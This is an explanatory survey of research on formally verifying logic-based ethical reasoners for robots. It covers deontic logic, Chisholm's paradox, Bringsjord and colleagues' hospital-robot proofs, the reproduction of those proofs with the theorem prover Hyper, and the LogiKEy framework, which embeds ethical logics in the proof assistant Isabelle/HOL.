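# Verifying logic-based machine ethics before autonomous robots are deployed

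## What it means to verify a robot's ethical reasoning

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to build machines whose behaviour meets ethical standards. In the part of the field that uses formal logic, people choose an ethical code, the rules and principles a robot's behaviour should satisfy, and translate it into logical formulas. A program called an ethical reasoner uses those formulas and the facts of the situation to work out whether an action is permitted, forbidden or obligatory. Verifying the reasoner means showing that its verdicts match the code, ideally before anyone depends on the robot.

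The need to verify a robot's ethical reasoning is fairly recent. Dennis and Slavkovik (2018) point out in *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong* that industrial robots have been strong enough to injure people for decades, but they work in separate spaces that only trained staff may enter. The machines that did share space with the public, such as automatic pool cleaners, were too weak to hurt anyone. Driverless cars and robots that help people at home are strong enough to cause injury and also share space with the public. Their designers cannot foresee every situation, so the machine now makes some decisions that designers used to make in advance.

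### Safe machines and machines that reason about ethics

The usual vocabulary comes from the philosopher James Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009). An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions do good or harm, intended or not, such as a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security, like a cash machine that pays out the right amount or a cockpit alarm that warns the pilot that the ground is near. An explicit ethical agent processes ethical information itself and determines what to do in a variety of situations, including some where principles conflict. A full ethical agent, such as a normal adult human, also has consciousness, intentionality and free will.

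Moor thought research should focus on explicit agents because they act "from" ethics and not merely according to it. A medicine cabinet that stays locked until a doctor enters a code behaves well, but it has no representation of a duty or a patient. A ward robot that derives "withhold this drug" from an allergy record and a rule against causing harm does represent them, even if the patient sees the same result. Dennis and Slavkovik think the locked cabinet is the better engineering wherever it is sufficient, since its makers can evaluate its moral choices while they build it. Explicit reasoning is for settings too complex or unpredictable for that.

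The border between implicit and explicit ethical agents is disputed. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allowed that it may sometimes be a matter of degree. Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, object that Moor's test requires inspecting the machine's internal logic, which is often too opaque to read. They propose an external test, under which an agent is explicitly ethical if the best available theory of its behaviour identifies certain actions as ethical and nobody can guarantee that it will always choose one of them. By this test, a floor-cleaning robot proven never to push a toddler down the stairs is only implicitly ethical, however much it reasons internally.

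That would make "verified explicit agent" close to a contradiction in terms. The disagreement is partly about words, and Moor's sense is more useful for robots that reason from a fixed code, because what matters there is that ethical principles produce the verdict. But Dyrkolbotn and colleagues also make a serious point. Many important norms are vague and depend on context, so nobody can list in advance every decision they permit. Where a machine has to interpret such norms, they argue, verification can at most guarantee that the machine will always take certain considerations into account. The classes are still used and examined, and Czyszczoń (2025) asks how well they serve regulators under the European Union's AI Act.

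An explicit reasoner's principles may be written by people or learned from examples, and the difference matters a great deal for verification. In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) argue that the main advantage of written rules is that engineers can examine them before the robot goes into service and they will not change afterwards. However, somebody must spell out all the necessary common sense in a formal language, and a broad guideline like "do no harm" can be formalised only in one narrow reading. Learning avoids much of that work, but it tends to produce a black box that gets most answers right without anyone being able to say why, or whether it will get the next one right. Charisi and colleagues doubt that such systems are fit for critical uses.

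Some systems combine symbolic and learned approaches. Dennis and Slavkovik describe GenEth, which learns a principle from ethicists' judgements and can then state that principle when it explains a decision, so people can inspect what it learned. The basic trade-off remains, though. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) write in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* that symbolic systems are often more transparent and easier to verify, while learned ones typically scale better.

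### What a logic consists of

A logic has several parts, and a claim about a "correct" reasoner may concern any of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) begins with a formal language, which consists of a set of symbols and a grammar for combining them. In such a language, "Adams is allergic to morphine" might become Allergic(adams, morphine). Next come the proof rules, which allow steps from some formulas to others based only on their form, such as from P and "if P then Q" to Q. The semantics defines when each formula is true. It also defines "follows" exactly, so that a conclusion follows from some premises if it is true under every interpretation that makes all the premises true.

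A logic's proof rules and semantics are defined separately, and nothing guarantees that they agree. Checking whether they do is part of metatheory, the study of what one can prove about a logic rather than within it. Four properties matter for a robot. In the table, "premises" means the ethical code together with the patient's record.

| Property | Definition | A robot asking whether it may give a drug |
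|---|---|---|
| Soundness | Whatever the logic proves really follows from the premises. | If the reasoner proves "the robot may give the drug", the code and the record really do imply it. |
| Completeness | The logic has a proof of whatever follows from the premises. | If the code and the record imply that the robot may give the drug, a proof of this exists. |
| Consistency | No one can derive a contradiction from the premises. | The reasoner can never derive both "the robot may give the drug" and "the robot may not". |
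| Decidability | Some algorithm always halts with a correct yes or no to whether a formula follows. | For any patient and any drug, a program can stop with the right answer to whether the permission follows. |

An unsound logic could allow an overdose, while an incomplete one could leave a patient in pain even though the ethical code permits relief. Inconsistent rules are also dangerous, because in classical logic every formula follows from contradictory premises. For example, two conflicting rules about visiting hours would let a sound reasoner prove that the robot may give any drug to anyone. Improving the proof rules would not fix this, because the error is in the premises people wrote.

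First-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", is complete, so a long enough search will find a proof if one exists. But it is also undecidable, as Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936. If no proof exists, the search may run forever, and a robot at a bedside cannot tell whether a search that is still running will ever end. A counter-model would settle the matter. In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) explain that one shows a formula is not provable by finding a situation in which all the premises hold and the formula fails. This matters all the more to them because they want a robot to act only on a proof that the action is permissible.

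Some logics are decidable, including at least one built for reasoning about what agents ought to do. But the more a logic can express, the more slowly machines tend to reason in it. Bringsjord and colleagues remark that even Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids harming humans, needs a more expressive logic than the one in their hospital example.

### Obligation, permission and prohibition

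Ordinary logic has no symbol for "ought". Deontic logic adds an operator, O, where O(p) means "it is obligatory that p". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) gives the traditional definitions of "permissible", "forbidden" and "optional" in terms of this operator. For example, giving a drug is permissible if withholding it is not obligatory, forbidden if withholding it is obligatory, and optional if neither giving nor withholding it is obligatory.

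The semantics is defined over acceptable worlds, which are all the ways the night shift could go in which everyone does what they ought to do. Giving the drug is obligatory if it happens in all of these worlds, permissible if it happens in at least one, and forbidden if it happens in none. O(p) does not imply p because the actual night may not be one of these worlds. For example, a nurse may forget a dose and still have been obliged to give it.

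The most studied system, standard deontic logic, adds two axioms to ordinary propositional logic, plus a rule that whatever is provable is also obligatory. One axiom lets obligation pass through conditionals: from O(if p then q) and O(p), infer O(q). The other rules out conflicts: if O(p), then not O(not p). Both look harmless, but Bringsjord and colleagues retell a puzzle by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm in which they do damage. Let s be "Jones performs life-saving surgery" and t be "Jones tells the patient he will". Now suppose:

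1. O(s). Jones ought to operate.
2. O(if s then t). It ought to be that, if he operates, he tells the patient.
3. If not s, then O(not t). If he does not operate, he ought not to say that he will.
4. Not s. He does not operate.

This situation is ordinary and has probably happened somewhere. Yet lines 1 and 2 give O(t), lines 3 and 4 give O(not t), and the axiom against conflicts makes the pair a contradiction. Every statement then follows, including permission to give any drug in the pharmacy. Testing the reasoner for programming errors would not expose the problem, since every step obeys the rules. Other deontic logics can handle duties that arise when another duty is broken. A robot that works with fallible humans will need one of these, so the choice of logic is a safety decision.

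### Verification, validation and two ways to prove things

Even if the logic is a good one, engineers still need to both verify and validate the robot. Verification shows that a system meets its written specification, while validation shows that the specification is the one people wanted. A ward robot might provably never exceed the maximum dose in its code, and so pass verification, but fail validation because the code lists adult doses and the patients are children. Charisi and colleagues treat validation as confirming that the system behaves as intended where it is used and satisfies outsiders, such as regulators and customers. This is harder for an ethical code than for a braking distance, because regulators, designers and users may each want a say in what the code contains. Mathematics can expose contradictions among their requirements, but it can't determine what those requirements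 should be.

Formal verification, which uses mathematics instead of sample runs, has two main forms. In deductive proof, engineers describe the system as a logical formula S and the desired property as a formula F, then derive "if S then F" using the rules of a logic. In model checking, they build a model that defines all possible runs of the system, and a program searches those runs to check whether F always holds. If F fails in some run, the model checker can return that run as a counterexample.

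Model checking can examine every case when a decision depends on only a few yes-or-no facts, but the number of cases doubles with each added fact. If a drug decision depends on ten such facts, a computer can check all 1,024 combinations in an instant, while a tester who tries a hundred covers less than a tenth of them. With thirty facts, there are over a billion combinations. A deductive proof can cover them all with one general argument, if a person or program can find it.

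Bringsjord and colleagues argue for proof over testing because of an old point about induction: a robot can succeed in a thousand trials and still fail the next. They are right, but a proof is certain only for the system as described, under the assumptions in the description. According to Farrell and colleagues, many specifications make this explicit by guaranteeing some properties on the assumption that others hold. If an assumption fails in use, on a hospital ward for example, the guarantee no longer holds, and nothing in the proof will show it. Moor would instead judge a robot's ethical competence area by area, by comparing its decisions with people's or, better, by assessing the reasons it gives.

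Proving that a reasoner has certain properties is also different from using the reasoner to prove its own verdicts. Some ethical reasoners are theorem provers that derive each verdict as they run. Dennis and Slavkovik accept that such verdicts can count as correct because of how they were derived, as long as the concepts supplied to the program capture the community's values. They add that this is harder to rely on as the formulas grow more complex, and that engineers may still need to verify some "sanity" properties from outside.

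### From sensor to movement

All of this concerns a program that takes in formulas and outputs a verdict, which is only one part of a robot. On the ward, a camera and a scanner produce numbers, and software turns these into facts, such as that the patient is Adams, that the syringe holds morphine, and that Adams is in pain. The ethical reasoner derives a verdict from these facts and the ethical code, and motors then turn the verdict into the movement of an arm. The reasoner may give a valid proof about the wrong patient if the scanner misreads a wristband, and a correct verdict still ends in a wrong dose if the arm slips.

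Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, match different checks to different layers of an autonomous robot: tests in real environments for the hardware, mathematical analysis and simulation tests for the continuous control of movement, and formal verification for the "agent", the component that makes the high-level choices. Formally verifying the agent is feasible because it rarely works with raw sensor values. It receives alerts about whether thresholds have been crossed, which leaves a discrete set of situations to search. Somebody must still choose the thresholds. There are many ways to turn a stream of readings into the proposition "Adams is in pain", and the logic does not help decide which is best.

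Fisher and colleagues verify the agent's choices given its beliefs, and they acknowledge that the guarantee does not cover the effects of those choices. They argue that no model of the real world is perfect, so the crucial thing to establish is that the agent never knowingly picks an option it believes to be unsafe. This distinction is useful, particularly to accident investigators, but it is less reassuring for patients, because an innocent mistake about a syringe can harm them as much as a deliberately unsafe choice. Dennis and Slavkovik find that work on machine ethics generally assumes, usually without saying so, that complex and nuanced information will reach the reasoner in usable form. They regard techniques for supplying this information as a key open problem.

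Charisi and colleagues judge full formal verification unrealistic for complete, complex systems, partly because of their size and partly because some components are not symbolic. More recent practice seems consistent with this view. Among the projects that Farrell and colleagues review is DAISY, a prototype for emergency-department triage whose developers worked with clinicians and patients from hospitals in York and Scarborough. It applies clinicians' rules to vital signs, reported symptoms and other patient information, then suggests diagnoses and tests, and a clinician makes the final judgement. People can examine and verify its decision process, but evaluation with real patients and acceptance by regulators remain open problems. The practical question for any robot that reasons from an ethical code is therefore which parts of the system its builders can verify before use and which they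 can assess only through trials.

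## Hospital robots that may act only on a proof

In 2006, Bringsjord and colleagues at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute proposed an unusually strict rule for robots in hospitals and other sensitive places. A robot may perform an action only if there is a proof, in a deontic logic that people have chosen, that the action is permissible. Finding nothing wrong with the action is not enough.

The group wanted to prove that such robots take only permissible actions and that they perform every relevant action that is obligatory for them, allowing for ties and conflicts between actions. The second requirement is needed because a robot that did nothing would satisfy the first.

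In the talk slides *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!*, Bringsjord (2006) divides the work into steps. Human overseers first select an ethical theory, principles and rules. Engineers then formalise the selection in a deontic logic and mechanise that logic so that a computer can search for proofs in it. After that, every action needs a proof, which the software must also be able to express in ordinary English. The group does not favour any ethical theory. A hospital could even combine theories, with a utilitarian rule for painkiller doses and fixed duties about mercy killing.

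The proofs draw on three sets of formulas. The first is the ethical code, including rules for the setting, such as which medical procedures are forbidden in which circumstances. The second is a general ontology of time, events, actions and agents, with no ethical content. A typical axiom in it is that if noon is later than ten and ten is later than eight, then noon is later than eight. The third contains facts about the particular place, such as the hospital's floor plan. Bringsjord and colleagues expected the three sets to total no more than about four million formulas. Since a proof may use any of these formulas, a wrong fact about the ward can produce a wrong permission, just as a bad moral rule can.

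### The case for proof over trials

The group thinks people can come to trust software only through its success on test cases or a proof that it will behave as expected. Its main objection to test cases is the problem of induction, that past successes do not guarantee the next one. "Enumerative induction will get us killed," Bringsjord writes more bluntly in his slides.

Bringsjord and colleagues also chose logic because ethicists already state their theories in declarative sentences and argue from them, so a logical formalisation stays close to the way ethicists work. Another reason is that people can inspect a proof if it has the right form. The group therefore prefers natural deduction, in which one makes a supposition, draws consequences and later discharges the supposition, much as mathematicians do. Many automatic provers instead use resolution, whose proofs hardly anyone can read.

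The argument is strong for the step from premises to verdict, because a proof covers all of that step and a thousand trials only sample it. But people can know several of the premises only by observation, for example that a monitor is reporting correctly or that an arm moves when the software commands it. The group's argument therefore still relies on induction, though only for the premises, and their worked example depends heavily on one premise of this kind.

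### Two robots on a night shift

The example is set in a hospital's intensive-care unit in 2020, which was fourteen years in the future at the time of writing. Robot R1 looks after a patient on life support. Doctors expect to wean her off it as her strength returns. Robot R2 looks after a patient in fair condition but extreme pain, who needs a very costly drug. R1 could end its patient's life support without authorisation to obtain organs for five people on waiting lists. R2 could delay the pain relief to save the hospital money.

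Standard deontic logic is awkward here because it doesn't represent agents. It can express "it ought to be the case that life support stays on", but not whose job that is. Bringsjord and colleagues instead used a logic that the philosopher John Horty devised and Yuko Murakami axiomatized. It has one operator for "R1 sees to it that P" and another for "R1 ought to see to it that P".

*Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (Lyon and van Berkel, 2024) gives a simple semantics for these logics (STIT is short for "see to it that"). Each agent's available choices divide the worlds possible at a given moment into groups. An agent chooses one group but cannot settle which world in it comes about, because other agents are choosing too. The agent sees to it that P if P is true in every world of the chosen group. Some groups count as best for that agent, and the agent ought to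 see to it that P if P is true in every world of those groups. Any combination of the agents' choices is possible, so no agent can block another's choice.

With two robots and two choices each, the ward has four possible outcomes. People ranked them in advance:

- Best: life support stays on and the other patient gets pain relief.
- Bad: life support stays on, but R2 delays the pain relief.
- Very bad: R1 ends life support, but the other patient gets pain relief.
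- Worst: R1 ends life support and R2 delays the pain relief.

The paper marks these with plus signs, minus signs and exclamation marks instead of numbers, to leave open whether anyone is measuring utility.

The four candidate codes are J, J∗, O and O∗. (The code O is unrelated to the obligation operator.) J is a harsh utilitarian code for R1, and J∗ extends it to R2. O is closer to common sense and covers R2, and O∗ extends it to R1. For each code, the overseers use the reasoner to check whether the best outcome follows.

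| Code in force | R1's duty | R2's duty | Outcomes still open if the robots do their duty | Does the best outcome follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | End life support | None | Very bad, worst | No |
| J∗ | End life support | Delay pain relief | Worst | No |
| O | None | Do not delay pain relief | Best, very bad | No |
| O∗ | Keep life support on | Do not delay pain relief | Best | Yes |

The proof for O∗ is short:

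1. O∗ is in force.
2. O∗ includes O, so R2 ought to see to it that there is no delay in pain relief.
3. O∗ also implies that R1 ought to see to it that life support stays on.
4. The robots do what they ought to do, so R2 gives the drug and R1 leaves life support on.
5. By the ranking, the outcome is the best one.

Bringsjord and colleagues conclude that only O∗ makes the best outcome obtainable, which is slightly too strong. O doesn't require R1 to leave life support on, but it doesn't prevent this either, and if R1 does so, the best outcome occurs. The queries show that O∗ is the only one of the four codes that guarantees the best outcome.

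The fourth line of the proof needs its own premise, which is that the robots meet all of what the paper calls their "stringent" obligations. This means that if a robot ought to see to it that it ought to see to it that P, then it does see to it that P. In Lyon and van Berkel's semantics, this premise is equivalent to assuming that the robots do everything they ought to do, though it sounds narrower. An agent's duties are the same in every world of a given moment, so "ought to be obliged" is equivalent to "ought". The authors call the assumption natural, which it is for a thought experiment, but for a real robot it amounts to assuming that the software has no faults and the arm never jams. Without it, the proof establishes only that the robots ought to bring about the best outcome.

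People also supplied the ranking, writing into the formulas that killing a patient is worse than leaving one in pain. The reasoner did not derive this or propose O∗. People also need to check the translation from English into formulas. In the May 2006 preprint, the English version of J∗ assigns the delay to R1, while the formula assigns it to R2. The slip is harmless in a paper, but if the mistake had been in the formula instead of the English, a theorem prover would have reasoned from it without detecting the error.

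The example also leaves out part of the proposal, which requires a proof for each action during the shift. The four queries help overseers choose a code before the shift starts, but the example never shows a robot checking whether it may take a particular action.

### Did anyone else get the same answer?

In *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014), three researchers in Germany, rewrote the codes and a slightly modified ranking from the 2006 paper in standard deontic logic, arguing that Murakami's logic is not essentially different. They translated the result into a description logic, one of a family of logics for categories and relations, and passed it to a theorem prover called Hyper. They published a shorter version in 2015 as *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics*.

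To test O∗, the researchers added the claim that there is an acceptable world in which the best outcome does not occur. Hyper derived a contradiction, so under O∗ the best outcome occurs in every acceptable world. The same test showed that J, J∗ and O do not guarantee this. A second reasoner, Pellet, confirmed the contradiction for O∗ in 2.548 seconds. Hyper took 2.596 seconds, nearly all of it for translation and only 0.048 seconds for the proof itself.

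This is a real check on the inference, because different people made it with a different logic and different software. The theorem is not quite the same, though. Furbach and colleagues asked Hyper only about acceptable worlds, where everyone does their duty, so their query builds in the obedience that the Rensselaer group had to assume separately. They write of the best outcome "coming to pass" under O∗, but their query does not cover the actual ward, where a robot might malfunction. They also borrowed the codes and most of the ranking, so their agreement is no evidence that either was well chosen.

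### What a permission test needs from its logic

A robot that follows the proposal literally searches for a proof that an action is permissible and takes the action only if it finds one. The logic therefore has to meet several demands.

If the logic is unsound, the robot may do something wrong with a certificate that permits it. This is arguably worse than an ordinary software fault, because staff have been told to trust certificates. Soundness is necessary but not sufficient, since false premises can still yield false permissions.

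An incomplete logic prevents the robot from doing things that its code allows. It also defeats the aim of having robots carry out their duties, because the robot will never recognise a duty that the logic cannot prove.

Even if the logic is complete, a code can contain too little to prove that some actions are permitted. In standard deontic logic, an action is permitted if there is no duty to refrain from it. If a code consists only of duties and prohibitions, one can prove permission only for obligatory actions. A robot with such a code could get permission to give a drug it must give, but not to open a door. Bringsjord and colleagues seem to have anticipated this, since they expect a real code to classify every basic action the robots can perform.

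If the ethical code is inconsistent, requiring a proof of permissibility gives no protection, because any action can then be proved both permissible and forbidden. A robot that looks only for permissions will stop searching before it finds the proof that the action is forbidden.

If the logic is undecidable, the robot may also wait forever for a proof. When the automated methods reach no verdict, Bringsjord and colleagues have the robot suspend its behaviour and consult people, who settle the question with interactive proof software. In his slides Bringsjord explains that people must help because "machines are such dim reasoners". He means a limit of computers in general, not just weak software, since in the slides that follow he places ethical reasoning beyond the reach of Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Better provers shorten many searches, but no program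 can settle every question in an undecidable logic.

Suspension works well for R1 because life support stays on if R1 freezes. But if R2 freezes, its patient does not get the drug, and code O forbids that delay. Suspension only prevents harm that comes from acting, not harm that comes from failing to act. Requiring a proof for inaction as well would not help much, because R2 might find no proof for either giving or withholding the drug, and it has to do one or the other.

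The group's laboratory at Rensselaer, the RAIR Lab, later took up this problem with a simulated robot that ought to help all injured soldiers but has only one health pack when it meets two of them. According to the lab, the only clear requirement is that the robot must not freeze. The lab cites a demonstration by Alan Winfield, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu in which a robot with a very simple morality had to choose which of two people, played by other robots, to save. It dithered and saved neither. The lab's own robot first looks for a creative solution, such as dividing the pack, and forces itself to choose if it finds none. This is sensible, but it means the robot acts even when the rules do not single out one action.

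Murakami had shown that the logic in the hospital example is decidable, so an endless search was avoidable in principle. But according to Lyon and van Berkel, the Rensselaer group's early implementation could verify proofs in Horty's logic and had no search procedure that was certain to stop. Lyon and van Berkel published such a procedure in 2024. It returns either a proof or a counter-model, which people can inspect to see the reason for a refusal.

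Lyon and van Berkel concede that logical methods like theirs might not suit decisions that a machine must make fast. They cite a result that reasoning about several agents' choices, even without obligations, is NEXPTIME-complete. Roughly, this means that in the worst case the computing time grows at least exponentially with the length of the formula.

### When somebody breaks a rule

Bringsjord and colleagues end their paper with three worries, and the most damaging is about human misconduct. Robots that follow the two target conditions never create an immoral situation themselves. But the people they work with will, and the conditions don't cover how a robot should respond. Chisholm's puzzle about Jones, the surgeon who ought to operate and doesn't, shows that standard deontic logic handles such cases badly.

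Besides the ordinary step from P and "if P then Q" to Q, the logic has the rule that whatever is provable is obligatory. That rule applies only to theorems, so nobody can use it to go from "P is true" to "P ought to be true". With ¬ for "not" and → for "if … then", the axioms are:

- A1: every tautology of ordinary propositional logic.
- A2: O(P → Q) → (O(P) → O(Q)).
- A3: O(P) → ¬O(¬P).

With s for "Jones performs the surgery" and t for "Jones tells the patient he will", the contradiction takes ten lines.

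| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | O(s) | Premise: Jones ought to operate |
| 2 | O(s → t) | Premise: it ought to be that, if he operates, he tells the patient |
| 3 | ¬s → O(¬t) | Premise: if he does not operate, he ought not to say he will |
| 4 | ¬s | Premise: he does not operate |
| 5 | O(s → t) → (O(s) → O(t)) | A2 |
| 6 | O(s) → O(t) | Lines 2 and 5 |
| 7 | O(t) | Lines 1 and 6 |
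| 8 | O(¬t) | Lines 3 and 4 |
| 9 | O(t) → ¬O(¬t) | A3 |
| 10 | ¬O(¬t) | Lines 7 and 9; contradicts line 8 |

A prover can derive any formula from lines 8 and 10, including that R1 has no obligation to keep life support on. So if the ward's records contain Jones's lapse, R1 can prove that ending life support is permissible, even though its code hasn't changed and Jones has nothing to do with its patient.

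Designers can at least search for such contradictions before deployment. Furbach and colleagues gave Hyper a puzzle of the same form, about a man who ought not to steal, steals, and therefore ought to be punished. Hyper found the contradiction in under two seconds, including translation. The researchers also examined two consistent rewordings, and both show that making the rules consistent can have drawbacks.

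One rewording puts the whole conditional inside the operator, giving "It ought to be that, if he steals, he is punished." But this already follows from the ban on stealing, because he does not steal in any acceptable world, so the conditional is true there by default. "It ought to be that, if he steals, he gets a medal" follows in the same way. The other rewording, which Furbach and colleagues prefer, applies the operator only to the consequence, as in line 3 above. Then, if he steals, the rule for the case in which he does not steal is trivially true, whatever consequence it states. Both versions would pass a consistency check. Logics with a separate operator for conditional duties handle such cases better, and Bringsjord and colleagues were already trying to mechanise some of these logics in 2006.

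The group also worries about generality, because the method cannot be used if people cannot formulate an ethical code for the robot. They advise against building robots for life-or-death situations unless ethicists and computer scientists can state the governing principles in clear English or another natural language. This is more a condition for using the method than a weakness of it, but the condition is demanding, and competitors who build robots by other means need not meet it.

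### Richer calculi and what they cost

Speed remains a concern, because Bringsjord and colleagues expected to need logics more expressive, and therefore slower, than the one in their hospital example. They were not very worried, because provers were improving every year and they believed existing ones could already handle millions of formulas fast enough.

Their later work mainly uses a more expressive logic, the deontic cognitive event calculus. It extends a first-order theory of events and their effects with operators for what agents know, believe, desire, intend, perceive and communicate. Each of these operators specifies an agent and a time, as in "the nurse believes at noon that the pump is off". The obligation operator takes two propositions, a circumstance and a duty. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, report that this prevents the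 standard contradictions that arise from an "ought" that takes only one proposition.

They needed the mental operators because the doctrine of double effect, an old principle about acts with both good and bad results, depends partly on whether the agent intends the harm. Ordinary first-order logic handles mental states badly. In their example, Moe owns the knife, and an investigator knows that the killer is the owner of the knife but doesn't know that the killer is Moe. If "knows" is an ordinary predicate, a prover may substitute "Moe" for "the owner of the knife" and conclude that the investigator does know that the killer is Moe, which contradicts what was given.

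Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested the calculus on two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley threatens two people. The doctrine allows the agent to divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person, but not to push that person in front of it. The software reached both verdicts. The scenarios contained 39 and 38 formulas. Simulating each course of events took between 0.6 and 1.1 seconds, and each further check took about half a second or less.

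These problems are roughly a hundred thousand times smaller than the theory the group had imagined for a hospital. The formalisation also omits one clause of the doctrine, that the agent would rather not have to act at all, because counterfactual reasoning is computationally hard. As in the hospital example, people supplied much of the ethics by hand, including the duty to save the two people and a value of minus one for each death.

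Some conditions in the 2017 test reverse the burden of proof. To check that the agent does not intend a harmful effect, the test requires that there be no proof that the agent intends it. A weak prover that misses such a proof errs towards approval, whereas under the 2006 rule it errs towards refusal, because it misses proofs that an action is permitted. Undecidability also becomes more dangerous, since no program can always confirm that a proof does not exist. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge the undecidability but are "cautiously optimistic", because people who verify software face the same difficulty and routinely overcome it.

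Because the doctrine depends on intentions, only some machines can be checked against it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving systems, each of which must hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. Only the other system complies with the doctrine, although an observer would see no difference between them. They conclude that a system can't be verified this way if nobody can read its intentions.

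Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, explain how their prover searches. The simplest approach would treat "believes" and "ought" as ordinary predicates, which is fast but leads to contradictions like the one about Moe. Another approach encodes the whole proof system inside first-order logic. The 2006 paper had recommended something similar to readers who wanted to check the hospital example for themselves, but it can be very slow. The prover uses a compromise called shadowing:

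1. Replace every formula that contains a mental or moral operator with a single opaque symbol, so that nothing can be substituted inside it.
2. Ask an ordinary first-order prover for a proof of the goal.
3. If there is none, apply the special rules for belief and obligation to generate new formulas.
4. Repeat until a proof appears or there is nothing new to add.

The published sketch assumes a first-order prover that reports failure whenever no proof exists. No program can do that in every case, so a real robot would need a time limit and a policy for what to do when time runs out. The simplified calculus in the sketch also uses resolution for its first-order steps, the method the group rejected in 2006 because people cannot follow it.

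Govindarajulu and colleagues left it to future work to prove the algorithm sound and complete. Those terms also have a different meaning here. RAIR Lab's *Cognitive Calculi* defines this family of calculi by taking a logical system and deleting its formal semantics, so that the inference rules alone fix what the operators mean. This approach has a respectable tradition in logic. But soundness usually means that the proof rules agree with a separately defined account of truth, and the moral and mental operators have no such account. One can still ask whether the software follows the rules and whether the rules ever lead to a contradiction, but people must judge whether the rules are the right ones. Horty's logic, with Murakami's axioms, is sound, complete and decidable, so the group gave up much of what a verifier would want in exchange for expressiveness.

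*AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) applied the calculus to a problem closer to real decisions, simulating a system that locks guns when firing them would be wrong. In one simulation the system locked an attacker's rifle, and the proof took less than a second. In the other it let police officers shoot the attacker, and the proof took three seconds on a laptop. Refusal is again the default. Once the system has proved that a shot is impermissible, the gun stays locked unless there is a proof that double effect overrides the ban. Three seconds is a long time for an officer facing a gunman, and if the proof comes too late, the officer cannot shoot in time.

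More recently the group has studied the facts that the reasoner receives. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, consider an agent that must solve an ethical problem using other agents' reports, which may contradict one another. Bringsjord, Giancola and colleagues (2024), in *Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception*, extend the work to agents whose own perception is compromised. They use inductive logics, in which an argument can support a conclusion without guaranteeing it.

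## Ethical theories checked in a proof assistant

Designers of a hospital robot must choose a deontic logic before they can write rules in it, and Chisholm's puzzle shows that a choice that looks reasonable can turn out badly. *Designing Normative Theories of Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) proposes testing the logic and the ethical theory together before putting either into a machine. Its framework, LogiKEy, runs inside a proof assistant, software that checks each step of a formal proof.

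They have a particular kind of robot in mind. One component plans actions by any method, including a neural network, and a separate ethical reasoner checks at least the critical actions against a written theory before the robot carries them out. LogiKEy is a method for building the second component, in three layers:

1. The first layer holds the logics, such as a deontic logic or a combination of several logics.
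2. The second holds an ethical or legal theory written in one of those logics, such as data-protection law.
3. The third holds applications, in which the theory governs a particular machine.

If a theory implies something absurd, the designer can change the logic itself, whereas most other tools come with a fixed logic.

All three layers are built on classical higher-order logic. Like first-order logic, it can express "every patient", but it can also express "every property of patients", which makes it rich enough to describe other logics. The group mostly uses the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL because it comes with two tools, Sledgehammer and Nitpick. Sledgehammer passes a conjecture to a range of automatic provers. Nitpick searches for a model, a small imaginary situation in which a set of sentences all hold or a conjecture fails.

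### Writing one logic inside another

Higher-order logic has no symbol for obligation, so LogiKEy defines one from the semantics of the deontic logic. This technique is called shallow semantical embedding. For standard deontic logic it works as follows:

1. Treat each sentence as a function from possible worlds to truth values. "R2 gives the drug" becomes the function that returns "true" for exactly those worlds in which R2 gives the drug.
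2. Introduce a relation R, where R(w, v) means that world v is ideal by the standards of world w.
3. Define O(p) as the function that returns "true" for w if p is true in every world that is ideal by the standards of w. In symbols, O(p) = λw. ∀v. (R(w, v) → p(v)), where "λw." means "the function that takes w and returns".
4. Require every world to have at least one ideal world.
5. Call a sentence valid if it is true in every world.

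The axioms of standard deontic logic follow from these definitions, so nobody has to add them by hand. For example, the axiom against conflicting obligations follows from step 4. If O(p) and O(not p) were both true, p would be both true and false in some ideal world.

A mistake in the definitions would produce the wrong logic, so the group requires a proof that each embedding is faithful. An embedding is faithful if a formula is valid in the original logic if and only if its translation is valid in higher-order logic.

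If a translation into higher-order logic is faithful, a formula is valid exactly when its translation is valid. So if a sound prover for higher-order logic proves the translation, the original formula is valid. Conversely, if the original formula is valid, a complete proof system for higher-order logic contains a proof of its translation.

Kurt Gödel's work implies that no proof system is both sound and complete for higher-order logic under its standard semantics, where "every property" covers every possible property. LogiKEy instead uses a more permissive semantics devised by Leon Henkin, for which sound and complete proof systems exist.

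Early faithfulness proofs were mostly done with pen and paper, and Benzmüller and colleagues concede that such a proof cannot show that the code is free of bugs. *Faithful Logic Embeddings in HOL* (Benzmüller, 2025) instead carries out the proof by machine, for a basic modal logic encoded in three ways. The "deep" version stores formulas as data and evaluates them in a model with a separate function, defined almost symbol for symbol as in a textbook. The other two versions are "shallow". In the heavier one, each formula takes the whole model as a parameter, while in the lighter one it takes only the current world.

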